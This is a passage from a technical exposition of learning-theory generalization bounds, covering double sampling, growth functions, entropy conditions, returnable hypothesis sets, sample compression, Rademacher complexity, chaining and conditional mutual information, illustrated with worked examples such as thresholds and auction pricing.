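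2. The ghost sample lemma, applied to the average error of g, turns a gap of 1/1200 between S and D into a gap of 1/2400 between S and S′.
3. For any input, even one with f(x) = 0, g(x) lies within μ of 0 with probability at most 2μ√t. The random discarding ensures this. So g usually stays clear of 0 on nearly the whole pool, including the ghost half.
4. The union bound runs over the sign patterns of votes that are within μ of 0 on at most a tiny fraction ρ of the pool. For large m, such votes can shatter at most 4ρm of the 2m points. The Sauer–Shelah lemma then limits the number of patterns to (e/(2ρ))^(4ρm).

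With ρ = 10^(−10), this count is about e^(9.3·10^(−9)·m), which is exponential in m. But the probability that a random split makes a given pattern misleading is at most 2e^(−2.2·10^(−8)·m), and this decays at more than twice the rate at which the count grows. The union bound therefore still shrinks as m increases, and the final bound is 4e^(−m/10^8). A polynomial number of patterns is sufficient for the double sampling argument but not necessary.

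Larsen and Ritzert's published value of t, 1024/γ², is much too small for the μ they use. The inequality in step 3 holds only if μ is at least 1/t, because g(x) can be exactly 0. For γ = 0.1, t is 102,400, and if the hypotheses in f are evenly divided on x, then g(x) = 0 with a probability of about 0.2%. For the proof to work, this probability must be below about 2 · 10^(−14). A larger t repairs the proof, since step 1 works for any t above 1024/γ². The number of examples is still on the order of d/γ² + ln(1/δ), with a larger constant.

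da Cunha, Larsen and Zou (2026), in *Boosting and the Expressive Power of Simple Weak Learners*, use t = 10^34/γ², which is large enough. They also replace d/γ² by a more precise measure, the γ-VC dimension, which Noga Alon and colleagues had introduced. This is the size of the largest set of points on which weighted votes over H can produce every pattern with a margin of at least γ at every point. For γ = 1 it is the ordinary VC dimension.

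Only the count in step 4 changes. For each vote, we first list the points of the pool where it is within μ of 0. There are at most 2ρm such points, so there are at most (e/ρ)^(2ρm) possible lists. On the rest of the pool every vote has an absolute value of at least μ, so by definition these votes can shatter at most d_μ points there, where d_μ is the μ-VC dimension. The listed points can add at most 2ρm to this. The Sauer–Shelah lemma therefore allows at most (e/ρ)^(d_μ + 2ρm) patterns for each list, and the total is at most

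(e/ρ)^(d_μ + 4ρm).

Since da Cunha and colleagues also prove that the γ-VC dimension is never more than a constant times d/γ², their bound is at least as good as the old one up to constants. For some simple classes it is much better. Decision stumps, which apply a threshold to one of k features, have a γ-VC dimension of at most about √k/γ, ignoring logarithms. With 100 features and γ = 0.01, that is on the order of 1,000, while 1/γ² is 10,000. For rectangles in a fixed number of dimensions, the γ-VC dimension also grows at close to 1/γ instead of 1/γ².

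These results describe how the sample size grows, but their constants are too large for choosing a sample size in practice. In the 2026 proof, μ is 10^(−33)·γ, so the relevant dimension is that of votes with almost no margin, and the number of examples must be at least 10^10 times that dimension. Both proofs also bring the true error down only to 1/200. To reach a smaller error ε, both papers train many such votes on overlapping or resampled parts of the data and take a majority vote among them, which multiplies the sample size by a constant times 1/ε.

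## From an expected number of hypotheses to a guarantee

The union bound over patterns works on one pool at a time. If a pool has N patterns, the event C happens for at most a fraction N·2^(−εm/2) of its splits. Vapnik and Chervonenkis keep the actual number N until almost the last line of their proof and only then replace it with its largest possible value, Π(2m). If we average over pools instead, we get

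P(some hypothesis in H is consistent with S and has true error above ε) ≤ 2E[N]2^(−εm/2).

The same step bounds the probability of a gap of more than ε between training and true error by 4E[N]e^(−ε²m/8). So an expected number of patterns is enough for a guarantee, and log E[N] replaces log Π(2m) in the sample size. But E[N] depends on D, so we need to know something about D to use the bound.

### Rare pools with many patterns

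Suppose 2% of students transferred from another school and have no homework record. The teacher's class H now contains every combination of a threshold for the other students and a pass-or-fail label for each transfer student. The population is so large that no student appears twice in the pool.

The growth function of this class is Π(2m) = 2^(2m), because a pool could consist entirely of transfer students. For m = 1,000 the probability of such a pool is about 10^(−3398), but the worst-case bound does not depend on this probability. A pool with K transfer students has at most (2m + 1)·2^K patterns. Each student multiplies 2^K by 2 with probability 0.02 and by 1 otherwise, so by 1.02 on average. The students are independent, so the average of 2^K is 1.02^2000, about 1.6 · 10^17, and E[N] is at most 3.2 · 10^20. The base-2 logarithm of this bound is about 68, compared with 2,000 for the growth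 function.

The average is still far above the typical count. A pool with the expected 40 transfer students has about 2 · 10^15 patterns, less than a hundred-thousandth of the average. Most of the average comes from pools with around 78 transfer students, though fewer than one pool in ten million has that many.

We can limit the influence of these pools because no event happens for more than 100% of the splits. This gives the sharper bound

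2E[min(1, N·2^(−εm/2))],

in which a pool with an enormous N counts only as a failure.

Markov's inequality offers a cruder way to use E[N]. It says that a nonnegative quantity exceeds t times its average with probability at most 1/t. So N is above 4E[N]/δ with probability at most δ/4, and we can apply the union bound to the remaining pools. This requires εm/2 ≥ log₂(16E[N]/δ²), while averaging directly requires only εm/2 ≥ log₂(2E[N]/δ). The detour through Markov's inequality therefore adds log₂(8/δ), which is about 7 for δ = 0.05. For 1,000 students and δ = 0.05, the methods compare as follows:

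| Count used in the bound | Largest true error of a consistent hypothesis |
|---|---|
| Growth function, Π(2m) | no guarantee |
| E[N], through Markov's inequality | 16.2% |
| E[N], averaged directly | 14.7% |
| N, with each pool's term capped at 1 | 13.1% |

All of these are far from the truth, since wrong choices about transfer students can add at most two percentage points to the error.

### The entropy condition

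Vapnik and Chervonenkis use a third measure, E[log₂N], which they call the entropy of the class. The logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithm, so

E[log₂N] ≤ log₂E[N] ≤ log₂Π(2m).

In the example, the three numbers are about 51, 68 and 2,000. Rare pools hardly affect the entropy, because even a pool with all 2^(2m) patterns contributes only 2m times its probability. Boucheron, Lugosi and Massart proved in 2000 that, for independent examples, log₂E[N] is at most log₂e (about 1.44) times E[log₂N], so the first two measures cannot be far apart. The free choices for transfer students almost reach this limit, with log₂E[N] at 57 and E[log₂N] at 40.

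The 1971 paper contains an exact condition for learning from a given distribution D. The largest gap between training and true error in H tends to 0 in probability as m grows if and only if

E[log₂N]/m → 0.

The number of patterns on the union of two sets of points is at most the product of the numbers on each set. If we divide a large pool into blocks, log₂N is therefore at most the sum of the logarithms for the blocks, which are independent. Vapnik and Chervonenkis use this to show that log₂N divided by the size of the pool is close to a constant c for almost every large pool.

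If c = 0, then log₂N is at most ε²m/8 on almost every large pool. On those pools the split bound is at most

2 · 2^(ε²m/8) · e^(−ε²m/8) = 2(2/e)^(ε²m/8),

which tends to 0. The other pools have a total probability that also tends to 0.

If c is above 0, almost every large pool has so many patterns that, by the combinatorial lemma behind the growth function, H shatters a fixed fraction of its points. However the pool is split, some hypothesis then labels the shattered points in the training half 1 and those in the ghost half 0. The remaining points are usually divided about evenly, so the gap between the errors on the two halves does not shrink as m grows. The halves are independent samples, and at least one of the two errors must be far from the true error, so the uniform guarantee fails.

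For the class with transfer students, c is 0.02. However large the sample S is, H contains a hypothesis that is right about every transfer student in S and wrong about every other transfer student, so that hypothesis has a true error about two percentage points above its training error.

### Convex regions in the plane

An infinite VC dimension rules out a single guarantee that covers every D, but the entropy may still be small for many distributions. Suppose each student is described by a homework average and an attendance rate, and H contains every convex region of the plane, with label 1 inside the region. If n points lie on a circle, the polygon with any subset of them as its corners contains none of the others. So H produces all 2^n patterns on these points for every n, and its VC dimension is infinite.

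Now suppose the points are uniform on a square. The points that a convex region labels 1 are exactly the pool points inside the smallest convex polygon around them, and the corners of this polygon determine it. So the number of patterns equals the number of subsets of the pool in convex position, meaning that every point of the subset is a corner. Pavel Valtr showed in 1995 that k uniform points in a square are in convex position with probability

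(C(2k − 2, k − 1)/k!)²,

which is 25/36 for four points. Multiplying by the C(n,k) subsets of size k and adding up gives E[N] on n points exactly:

| Points | Expected number of patterns | All patterns |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 438 | 1,024 |
| 100 | 1.5 · 10^10 | 1.3 · 10^30 |

For a general bound, C(n,k) is at most n^k/k! and C(2k − 2, k − 1) is at most 4^k, so each term is at most (16n)^k/(k!)³. A sum of cubes of positive numbers is at most the cube of their sum, and therefore

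E[N] ≤ e^(3(16n)^(1/3)), or about e^(7.6·n^(1/3)).

The logarithm grows only like the cube root of the number of points, so the entropy condition holds. If a convex region determines the true labels, about 4,700 examples are enough that, with probability 95%, every consistent region has a true error of at most 10%. If the points were on the circle, no number of examples would be enough.

### Counting only what the learner could return

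So far we have counted every labelling of the pool that H can produce. But a guarantee for the learner only has to cover the hypotheses that the learner might return, and there may be far fewer of these. The double sampling argument lets us count only those, subject to one condition.

Let R be a set of hypotheses that depends on the pool but not on how we split it, so that swapping examples between S and S′ leaves R unchanged. Suppose R always contains ĥ, the hypothesis that the learner returns on S. Then

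P(err(ĥ) − err_S(ĥ) > ε) ≤ 2E[size of R]e^(−ε²m/8).

The proof is the same as for the whole class, with R in place of the list of patterns. The ghost sample lemma applies to ĥ because ĥ depends only on S, and we can again ignore its condition on m. Since R contains ĥ, the probability of a gap above ε is at most twice the probability that some hypothesis in R has an error on S′ at least ε/2 above its error on S. When we fix the pool and swap at random, R stays the same, so the union bound adds one Hoeffding term, e^(−ε²m/8), for each hypothesis in R. Averaging over pools gives the result.

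If the learner always returns a consistent hypothesis, the random-split argument only has to consider training halves with no errors, and it gives the bound 2E[size of R]2^(−εm/2) instead. In both cases, hypotheses with the same pattern on the pool count only once.

The natural choice for R is the returnable set, which contains every hypothesis that the learner would output when trained on some half of the pool. S is one of those halves, so the set contains ĥ. If the learner makes random choices, we can fix them before the data arrive and apply the theorem to the resulting deterministic learner.

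We cannot shrink the set further to {ĥ}, because this set can change when we swap two students and so fails the condition. If {ĥ} were allowed, the bound would be 2e^(−ε²m/8) for every learner. That bound is false for a learner in the birthday example that memorises the birthdays of the students in S and predicts "odd" for everyone else. As we saw, its training error is 0 and its true error is about 1/4 or more at every sample size. When we swap two students, the learner memorises a different birthday, so ĥ changes. Since ĥ contains information about the split, the split is no longer random once we know ĥ. The bounds based on conditional mutual information in the next section measure how much information of this kind the output contains.

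The memorising learner's returnable set can have a member for almost every half of the pool. There are C(2m, m) halves, a number that grows almost as fast as 4^m. The factor e^(−ε²m/8) shrinks too slowly to offset this growth, so the theorem correctly gives no guarantee.

### Good and bad empirical risk minimisers

Daniely, Sabato and colleagues (2013), in *Multiclass Learnability and the ERM Principle*, proved a version of this theorem that they call the Double Sampling Lemma. They needed it for problems with many possible labels, where one ERM learner can succeed while another for the same class fails completely. When there are only two labels, any two ERM learners for the same class need the same amount of data, up to a constant times ln(1/ε).

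Their example uses a finite set X of inputs. The possible labels are the subsets of X and one extra label, "blank". For every subset A, the class contains a hypothesis that labels each input in A with A and every other input "blank". A single non-blank label therefore identifies the target hypothesis.

A good learner returns the all-blank hypothesis if it has seen only blanks, and otherwise returns the hypothesis that a non-blank label reveals. For any given target, its returnable set therefore has at most two members. The learner can go wrong only if its sample contains no non-blank input, so (1/ε)ln(1/δ) examples are enough to keep its error to at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. For ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, that is 93 examples, the same number required for a single hypothesis fixed in advance.

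A bad learner that has seen only blanks returns the hypothesis in which A is the set of all inputs it has not seen. This hypothesis also makes no training errors, so the learner is an ERM, but if the target labels everything blank, the hypothesis is wrong on every unseen input. Suppose X has 1,001 inputs, one with probability 90% and the other thousand sharing the remaining 10% equally. After 6,900 examples the learner has still missed about half of the rare inputs, so its true error is about 5%. If X is infinite, the bad learner never succeeds, while the good one still needs only 93 examples.

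These two learners choose from the same class, so no count for the whole class can distinguish them. The difference appears only in the returnable set. Daniely and colleagues derive from this the rough design principle that a good ERM learner considers few hypotheses for each possible target.

### Setting a price from past sales

Syrgkanis (2017), in *A Sample Complexity Measure with Applications to Learning Optimal Auctions*, arrived at the same set from economics. Take an ERM learner with a fixed rule for breaking ties. Its split-sample growth rate τ(n) is the largest number of different hypotheses that it can return when we train it on halves of a sample of n points. With two samples of size m, that is τ(2m). Syrgkanis proves that, on average over S, the learner's hypothesis falls short of the best one in the class by at most

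√(2 ln τ(2m)/m).

The proof uses random signs, which the next section explains.

In the simplest application, a seller offers an item at a fixed price between 0 and 1. Each buyer has a private value, drawn from D, and buys if it is at least the price. The seller knows the values of m past buyers and chooses the price that would have earned the most from them. The revenue from a buyer is either the price or zero, so varying the price gives infinitely many lists of revenues on any pool that contains a positive value. We therefore cannot count patterns, and would normally need a cover.

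Counting returnable prices is much easier. If past buyers had the values 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8, a price of 0.4 would have sold to two of them for a total of 0.8, but a price of 0.5 would have sold to the same two for a total of 1. In general, the seller can raise the price to the next value in the sample without losing a sale, so the best price is always a sample value and the returnable set has at most 2m members. For m = 1,000 the average shortfall is at most √(2 ln(2,000)/1,000), about 0.12.

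The same reasoning applies to more complicated auctions. If each of n bidders has their own minimum price, the learner can return at most (2m)^n combinations of prices, and the bound becomes √(2n·ln(2m)/m). For auctions of several items, Syrgkanis's count removes a logarithmic factor from the sample sizes required in earlier work.

### The factor 1/δ

An average shortfall of 0.12 does not tell the seller how likely a much worse result is. Since the shortfall is never negative, Markov's inequality applies, and Syrgkanis obtains

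(1/δ)√(2 ln τ(2m)/m)

with probability at least 1 − δ. For δ = 0.05 this is about 2.5, which is useless because the revenue never exceeds 1.

With a fixed class of hypotheses, we could do better by applying McDiarmid's inequality to the largest gap over the class. The inequality applies to any quantity that changes very little when we replace one example. But replacing an example may also change the returnable set, and the largest gap over the new set could be quite different. Syrgkanis therefore leaves open whether the factor 1/δ is necessary.

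It is not. The theorem above does not require the largest gap to be stable, because it holds the pool fixed and bounds the probability of a gap for each price separately. Revenues lie between 0 and 1, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to them just as it does to errors. Setting 2τ(2m)e^(−ε²m/8) equal to δ gives

ε = √(8 ln(2τ(2m)/δ)/m),

which is about 0.30 for the seller. Now δ appears only inside a logarithm. With δ = 0.001 instead of 0.05, the bound rises from 0.30 to 0.35, while the bound from Markov's inequality rises from 2.5 to 123.

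Much of the 0.30 comes from the ghost sample step, which allows the revenue on S′ to differ from the true revenue by ε/2, or 0.15. With 1,000 buyers, an allowance of √(ln 2/(2m)), about 0.019, already makes Hoeffding's bound on the failure probability equal to 1/2. With this smaller allowance, the estimated revenue exceeds the true revenue by at most

√(2 ln(2τ(2m)/δ)/m) + √(ln 2/(2m))

with probability at least 1 − δ. The first term is Syrgkanis's average bound with 2τ(2m)/δ in place of τ(2m). For the seller, the total is 0.17.

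To compare the chosen price with the best fixed price, we also have to allow for the best price doing worse on the sample than in expectation. Hoeffding's inequality for a single price covers this and adds about 0.04 to the bound.

The lemma by Daniely and colleagues had already answered the question for errors of 0 and 1, since it depends on ln(1/δ). *Hypothesis Set Stability and Generalization* (Foster, Greenberg and colleagues, 2019) extended this to any loss between 0 and 1. Its theorem has larger constants and gives about 0.61 for the seller, but it also covers learners that first choose a whole class from the data.

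### Hypotheses rebuilt from a few examples

Each of the seller's possible prices comes from a single past buyer. When a few examples determine the hypothesis, a simpler proof works without a ghost sample.

Floyd and Warmuth (1995), in *Sample Compression, Learnability, and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension*, study learners of this kind. A sample compression scheme of size k consists of a compression function, which selects at most k of the training examples, and a reconstruction function, which turns the selected examples into a hypothesis. This hypothesis must label the whole sample correctly whenever some hypothesis in H does. For rectangles with sides parallel to the axes, the compression function keeps the leftmost, rightmost, highest and lowest positive examples, and the reconstruction function returns the smallest rectangle that contains them. For the teacher's thresholds, one example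 is enough, namely the passing student with the lowest average.

Each hypothesis that a scheme can return on a pool of 2m examples corresponds to a set of at most k of them, so there are at most C(2m,0) + … + C(2m,k) such hypotheses. For rectangles, the Sauer–Shelah lemma gives the same number for the whole class, so counting only the returnable hypotheses does not improve the bound.

The direct proof, which Floyd and Warmuth take from an unpublished 1986 manuscript by Littlestone and Warmuth, does improve it:

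1. List all sets of at most k positions among the m places in the sample. This list exists before we draw any data.
2. For one set of i positions, draw the examples in those places first. They determine a hypothesis.
3. Draw the other m − i examples. They are independent of the hypothesis, so if its true error is above ε, it labels all of them correctly with probability less than (1 − ε)^(m−i).
4. Add up these probabilities over all the sets on the list.

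The probability that the learner returns a hypothesis with a true error above ε is therefore at most

C(m,0)(1 − ε)^m + C(m,1)(1 − ε)^(m−1) + … + C(m,k)(1 − ε)^(m−k).

The union bound is valid here because it runs over positions, even though the corresponding hypotheses depend on the data. The examples outside the selected positions serve as a test sample, so a ghost sample is unnecessary.

For ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the proofs require these sample sizes:

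| Class | Proof specific to the class | Compression | Double sampling with the growth function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | 104 | 194 | 726 |
| Rectangles | 480 | 520 | 2,148 |

Compression gives a bound close to that of the special proof for rectangles. It improves on double sampling mostly because its bound contains the factor (1 − ε)^m, about e^(−εm), while the double sampling bound contains 2^(−εm/2), about e^(−0.35εm).

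A similar argument works for the seller, even though there is no hypothesis without errors. Test each buyer's value, as a price, on the other m − 1 buyers. By Hoeffding's inequality and a union bound over m prices, no price has an average revenue on the other buyers more than √(ln(m/δ)/(2(m − 1))) above its true revenue, with probability at least 1 − δ. Including the buyer who supplied the price changes the average by at most 1/m. For m = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the total is 0.071. The bounds for the seller, all at 95% confidence, are:

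| Argument | Estimated revenue exceeds true revenue by at most | Chosen price earns less than the best price by at most |
|---|---|---|
| Average bound and Markov's inequality | – | 2.47 |
| Double sampling, allowance ε/2 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Double sampling, smaller allowance | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Compression to one buyer | 0.07 | 0.12 |

So the seller can have 95% confidence in a shortfall of at most 0.12, which is as small as Syrgkanis's bound on the average.

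### Which classes have small compression schemes

Every finite class has a compression scheme of size at most log₂|H|. Floyd and Warmuth construct it from the Halving algorithm, which goes through the examples one at a time and predicts each label by a majority vote of the hypotheses that have been right so far. Each wrong prediction eliminates at least half of these hypotheses, so the algorithm makes at most log₂|H| mistakes. The scheme keeps only the examples the algorithm got wrong. To reconstruct the hypothesis, we run the algorithm again on these examples alone.

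For infinite classes, Floyd and Warmuth found a compression scheme of size d whenever H is a "maximum" class, one that reaches the Sauer–Shelah bound on every finite set of points. Unions of at most s intervals are an example. Floyd and Warmuth also asked whether every class of VC dimension d has a scheme of size at most a constant times d. *Near-Quadratic Sample Compression for All VC Classes* gives every such class a scheme of size not much above d².

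A scheme may also store b additional bits. Each set of examples can then produce 2^b hypotheses, so we multiply the bound by 2^b. With these bits, we can compress any class of VC dimension d by boosting. The learner trains on the order of ln m hypotheses, each on a number of examples proportional to d, and takes a majority vote. The stored examples, with a few bits for each to record which hypothesis used it, are enough to rebuild the vote. The scheme's size grows slowly with m, but the bound still tends to 0.

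### Classes that depend on the data

In practice, the training sample often influences the choice of hypothesis class as well as the choice of hypothesis within it. People use the sample to select features, rescale the inputs or learn a representation, and then fit a hypothesis. *Machine Learning with Data Dependent Hypothesis Classes* (Cannon, Ettinger and colleagues, 2002) extends the theory of Vapnik and Chervonenkis to this case. In its two-stage setup, the sample S first determines a class H_S, and the learner then minimises the training error within H_S.

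The proof hardly changes. In the ghost sample lemma, we pick h_S from H_S, so h_S still depends only on S. In the union bound, we count the patterns of all the classes that arise from halves of the pool, a collection that does not depend on the split.

Suppose each student is described by 1,000 numbers instead of a single average. The class of all balls in 1,000 dimensions has VC dimension 1,001, so 1,000 examples do not give a useful guarantee. Now suppose the teacher uses only balls that are centred on a student in the training sample and give the label 1 to the students inside. The pool contains at most 2m centres, and each produces at most 2m + 1 patterns as the radius grows, since the ball takes in the other students in order of distance. With m = 1,000, that makes about 4 million patterns, regardless of the number of dimensions. With probability 95%, every such ball that is consistent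 with the 1,000 training examples has a true error of at most 5.5%.

Counting can also be far too pessimistic. Suppose the teacher predicts the average exam score in S for every student. Almost every half of the pool may have a slightly different average, so with m = 1,000 there are up to 10^600 returnable predictions, and the bound is useless. Yet all these predictions lie between 0 and 1, so a cover of 40 values is enough, as in the earlier example. *Algorithmic Luckiness* (Herbrich and Williamson, 2002) combines the two ideas by covering only the functions that the given algorithm could have learned. For the algorithm that separates two classes with the largest possible margin, the paper's bound takes advantage of a large margin, a solution determined by few examples and tightly clustered data.

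Another way to deal with small differences is to measure how much the class changes when we replace one training example. Foster and colleagues call the classes H_S β-stable if, after such a replacement, every hypothesis in the old class has a counterpart in the new one whose loss on any example differs by at most β. For the average score, β is 1/m. The largest gap over H_S then changes by at most 1/m + 2β when we replace an example, so McDiarmid's inequality works again. As a result, δ enters the bound only through the term

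(1 + 2βm)√(ln(1/δ)/(2m)),

which is 0.12 for the average score with m = 1,000 and δ = 0.05.

The bound has a second term for the size of the classes, and *Hypothesis Set Stability and Generalization* shows how to control it for bagging. Bagging trains many predictors on random subsamples of S and averages them. If each subsample has p examples, every predictor is trained on one of the C(2m, p) subsets of that size in the pool. The gap between training and true error tends to 0 if p grows more slowly than √m and the number of subsamples grows faster than p. This holds even if the averaging weights depend on the data, as long as no single weight is much larger than the others.

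*Stability, Complexity and Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds* (2025) uses a related approach to bound the average of the largest gap over a random, data-dependent set. Most earlier bounds for such sets contain information-theoretic terms, which the paper replaces with a stability parameter. An adjustable quantity in its bound interpolates between the bounds for a single stable learner and the classical bounds for a fixed class.

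## The same argument in expectation: random signs and information

The bounds so far limit the probability of a large gap between training and true error. The ghost sample also gives a bound on the average gap. The argument for the average needs no lower bound on m, and it uses a count of patterns only at the end, if at all.

### From the true error to random signs

Let G be the largest value of err(h) − err_S(h) over all hypotheses h in H. G depends on the random sample S, and we want to bound the average of G.

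1. The true error of h is the average of its error on S′ over all ghost samples. So for a fixed S, G is the largest average of err_S′(h) − err_S(h) that any h achieves.
2. The largest of several averages is at most the average of the largest value, by Jensen's inequality. For example, each of a thousand fair coins averages five heads in ten flips, but the highest count among them averages 9.6. Therefore E[G] ≤ E[sup_h (err_S′(h) − err_S(h))].
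3. Let e_i(h) be 1 if h mislabels the i-th training example and 0 otherwise, and let e′_i(h) be the same for the i-th ghost example. Swapping the members of a pair changes the sign of e′_i(h) − e_i(h) but not the distribution of the data. So the right-hand side in step 2 equals E[sup_h (1/m)Σσ_i(e′_i(h) − e_i(h))], where the σ_i are independent random signs, each 1 or −1 with probability 1/2.
4. The supremum of a sum is at most the sum of the suprema, so we can separate the ghost terms from the training terms. Both samples have the same distribution, and −σ_i has the same distribution as σ_i, so the two parts have the same average.

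Together, these steps show that

E[G] ≤ 2R, where R = E[sup_h (1/m)Σσ_i e_i(h)].

R is the Rademacher complexity of the class. *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity and Dudley's Entropy Integral* (Sonoda, Mizuno and colleagues, 2025) gives the derivation in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer checks step by step.

Steps 1 and 2 work for a ghost sample of any size, and Harvey begins with a single test point. But the error on one point is always 0 or 1, so it is far too variable for the later steps. He therefore replaces that point with m points.

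To see what R measures, we can write labels and predictions as −1 and 1. Then e_i(h) = (1 − y_i·h(x_i))/2, where y_i is the label of the input x_i. The constant 1/2 contributes nothing on average, and −σ_i·y_i is again a random sign. So

2R = E[sup_h (1/m)Σσ_i h(x_i)],

which is the best match between the class and a list of random signs. It also equals 1 − 2q, where q is the average training error of an ERM if we replace the labels with coin flips. A single hypothesis gets half of the coin flips wrong, so q = 1/2 and the bound is 0. A class that produces every pattern fits the coin flips perfectly, so the bound is 1 and gives no guarantee.

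When the students are in order of grade, the running sum of their signs is a random walk, and the average maximum of this walk gives 2R ≈ 1.6/√m for the teacher's thresholds. With 10,000 students, the threshold that best fits the coin flips gets 49.2% of them wrong on average, and the average gap is at most 1.6 percentage points. The best threshold h* does not depend on S, so its gap averages zero. The ERM threshold's true error therefore exceeds that of h* by at most 1.6 points on average.

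### Massart's lemma

For most classes we cannot calculate R exactly, but we can bound it with a count. Let V be a set of N lists of m numbers, and let r be the largest length √(Σv_i²) of any list v in V. Massart's lemma says that

E[max_v Σσ_i v_i] ≤ r√(2 ln N).

The proof compares exponentials. For any λ > 0,

e^(λE[max_v Σσ_i v_i]) ≤ E[e^(λ·max_v Σσ_i v_i)] ≤ Σ_v E[e^(λΣσ_i v_i)] ≤ N·e^(λ²r²/2).

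The first inequality is Jensen's. The second replaces the largest of N positive terms with their sum, so it corresponds to the union bound. The third is the estimate used to prove Hoeffding's inequality. Taking logarithms, dividing by λ and choosing λ = √(2 ln N)/r gives the lemma.

A pattern of m predictions, each −1 or 1, has length √m. If N is the number of patterns on S, then

E[G] ≤ E[√(2 ln N/m)].

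Here we count patterns on the m training points instead of the 2m points of the pool. This is now valid because the randomness is in the signs, which are independent of S, and step 4 has already separated the two halves. For the teacher with 10,000 students, N is 10,001 and the bound is 4.3 percentage points, compared with 1.6 from the exact complexity.

Syrgkanis's average bound for the seller comes from applying Massart's lemma, before step 4, to the differences between the two halves. The list then contains one entry for each returnable price, and swaps do not change it.

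Some classes don't need a count at all. Suppose a prediction is a weighted sum w·x of the input's coordinates, where the weight vector w has length at most W and the inputs have length at most X. The best match with the signs is then W times the length of the vector Σσ_i x_i. The average squared length of this vector is the sum of the squared lengths of the x_i, because the products σ_iσ_j for different i and j average to zero. Hence

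R ≤ WX/√m,

in any number of dimensions. Sonoda and colleagues verified this bound in Lean too. If the loss never changes faster than the prediction, a result called the contraction inequality extends the bound to the loss. Counting patterns would not help here when the number of dimensions exceeds m, because linear rules can then produce every pattern on the sample.

### Returning to high probability

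McDiarmid's inequality turns the average into a statement about almost every sample. Replacing one training example changes each training error by at most 1/m, and so changes G by at most 1/m. The inequality then says that

P(G ≥ E[G] + t) ≤ e^(−2mt²).

So with probability at least 1 − δ, every hypothesis in H satisfies

err(h) ≤ err_S(h) + 2R + √(ln(1/δ)/(2m)).

With 10,000 students and δ = 0.01, the last term is 1.5 points. The guarantee for thresholds is therefore 3.1 points with the exact complexity and 5.8 with Massart's lemma. The probability version of the argument gave 5.6, so the two versions give similar guarantees when both rely on counting.

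Harvey uses Markov's inequality instead of McDiarmid's. Markov's inequality requires an average gap of at most εδ, so the sample size in his proof grows like 1/δ² instead of ln(1/δ).

### Counting at several scales

Massart's lemma gives a bound of order √(d·ln(m/d)/m) on the average gap for a class of VC dimension d. The logarithm appears because the lemma, like the union bound, does not use the fact that many patterns are similar.

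We can use these similarities by counting in two steps. We sort the 10,000 students by grade and keep 101 thresholds, one below all the students and one after every hundredth student. Every other threshold disagrees with the nearest kept one on at most 50 students, so its match with the signs is the kept threshold's match plus a correction. Massart's lemma gives a bound of 3.0 points for the 101 kept patterns. Each correction is a list with 2 or −2 in at most 50 places and 0 elsewhere, so its length is at most √200, about 14, compared with 100 for a full pattern. There may be 10,001 corrections, but because they are short they add only 0.6 points to the bound. The total is 3.6 points, compared with 4.3 from a single count.

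Chaining repeats this at every scale. At stage j we keep about 2^j thresholds and correct from each one to the nearest threshold at the next stage. The number of corrections doubles at each stage, so the factor √(2 ln N) grows only like √j, while the length of the corrections shrinks by a factor of √2. The sum over all stages is therefore finite and does not depend on m. For thresholds, the average gap is at most about 9.0/√m.

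With 10,000 students, the bound from chaining at every scale is 9.0 points, much worse than the bound from a single count. It becomes smaller than the bound from Massart's lemma only above about 4·10^17 students. Chaining is useful for showing how the gap depends on m, but its constants are large.

The general form is Dudley's entropy integral, which Sonoda and colleagues prove with explicit constants. For functions whose root-mean-square size on the sample is at most c, and any α between 0 and c/2,

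R ≤ 4α + (12/√m)·∫ √(ln N(u)) du, with u running from α to c/2.

N(u) is the covering number of the class on the sample at tolerance u, with distances measured as a root mean square instead of point by point. Two error patterns at distance u differ on a fraction u² of the points. David Haussler proved in 1995 that a class of VC dimension d has N(u) ≤ e(d + 1)(2e/u²)^d for every m. The integral is then at most a constant times √d, even for α = 0, so the average gap is at most of order √(d/m). McDiarmid's inequality then gives the agnostic sample size of order (d + ln(1/δ))/ε², without the factor ln m.

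### What the output reveals about the split

Random signs bound the gap of the worst hypothesis in the class, but a particular learner may have a much smaller gap. Steinke and Zakynthinou (2020), in *Reasoning About Generalization via Conditional Mutual Information*, measure how much the learner's output reveals about the split. They fix a pool of m pairs, and a hidden fair coin for each pair decides which of its two examples the learner receives. The learner returns ĥ. The conditional mutual information I is the average amount by which seeing ĥ reduces uncertainty about the coins for someone who already knows the pool. We measure I in nats (one bit is ln 2, about 0.69 nats). A learner that ignores its data has I = 0. The memorising learner in the birthday example reveals nearly every coin, so its I is close to the maximum, m·ln 2.

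For losses between 0 and 1, the average gap between the true and training error of ĥ is at most

√(2I/m).

The proof compares the real coins with fresh ones. Let g be the error of ĥ on the ghost half minus its error on the training half, so the average of g is the gap we want to bound. The Donsker–Varadhan inequality says that, for any λ > 0,

λE[g] ≤ I + ln E[e^(λg*)],

where g* is the same difference calculated with fresh coins that had no influence on ĥ. With fresh coins, ĥ is a hypothesis fixed in advance, and Hoeffding's estimate bounds the last term by λ²/(2m). So E[g] ≤ I/λ + λ/(2m), and λ = √(2mI) gives the result.

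Futami and Fujisawa (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Sequential Decision Making*, explain how the two methods are related. Both express the average gap as a correlation between the coins and the losses. Rademacher complexity bounds this correlation by its worst case over the class, while the information bound uses how much the learner reveals about the coins. The paper also extends the information bound to data that depend on the learner's earlier decisions, by measuring the information round by round.

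### Back to counting

Once we fix the pool, a learner without random choices can return only the hypotheses in its returnable set. A quantity with N possible values carries at most ln N nats of information. Therefore

I ≤ E[ln(size of the returnable set)].

This turns the information bound into a counting bound. The seller's price is one of at most 2,000 values in the pool, so the information I is at most 7.6 nats and the average gap is at most 0.12, as in Syrgkanis's bound.

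The information can be much smaller than this, because some outputs are far more likely than others. Suppose the teacher's problem is realisable and the learner returns the lowest passing grade in S as its threshold. The lowest passing grade in the pool is in S with probability 1/2. If it is not, the next one is in S with probability at least 1/2. We can therefore identify the output by going up the passing grades and asking whether each is in S, stopping at the first yes. The chance of reaching each question is at most half the chance of reaching the one before, and each answer carries at most one bit, so I is at most 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …, or two bits, however large the sample is. Steinke and Zakynthinou prove that some ERM for thresholds has a value of I that does not grow with m.

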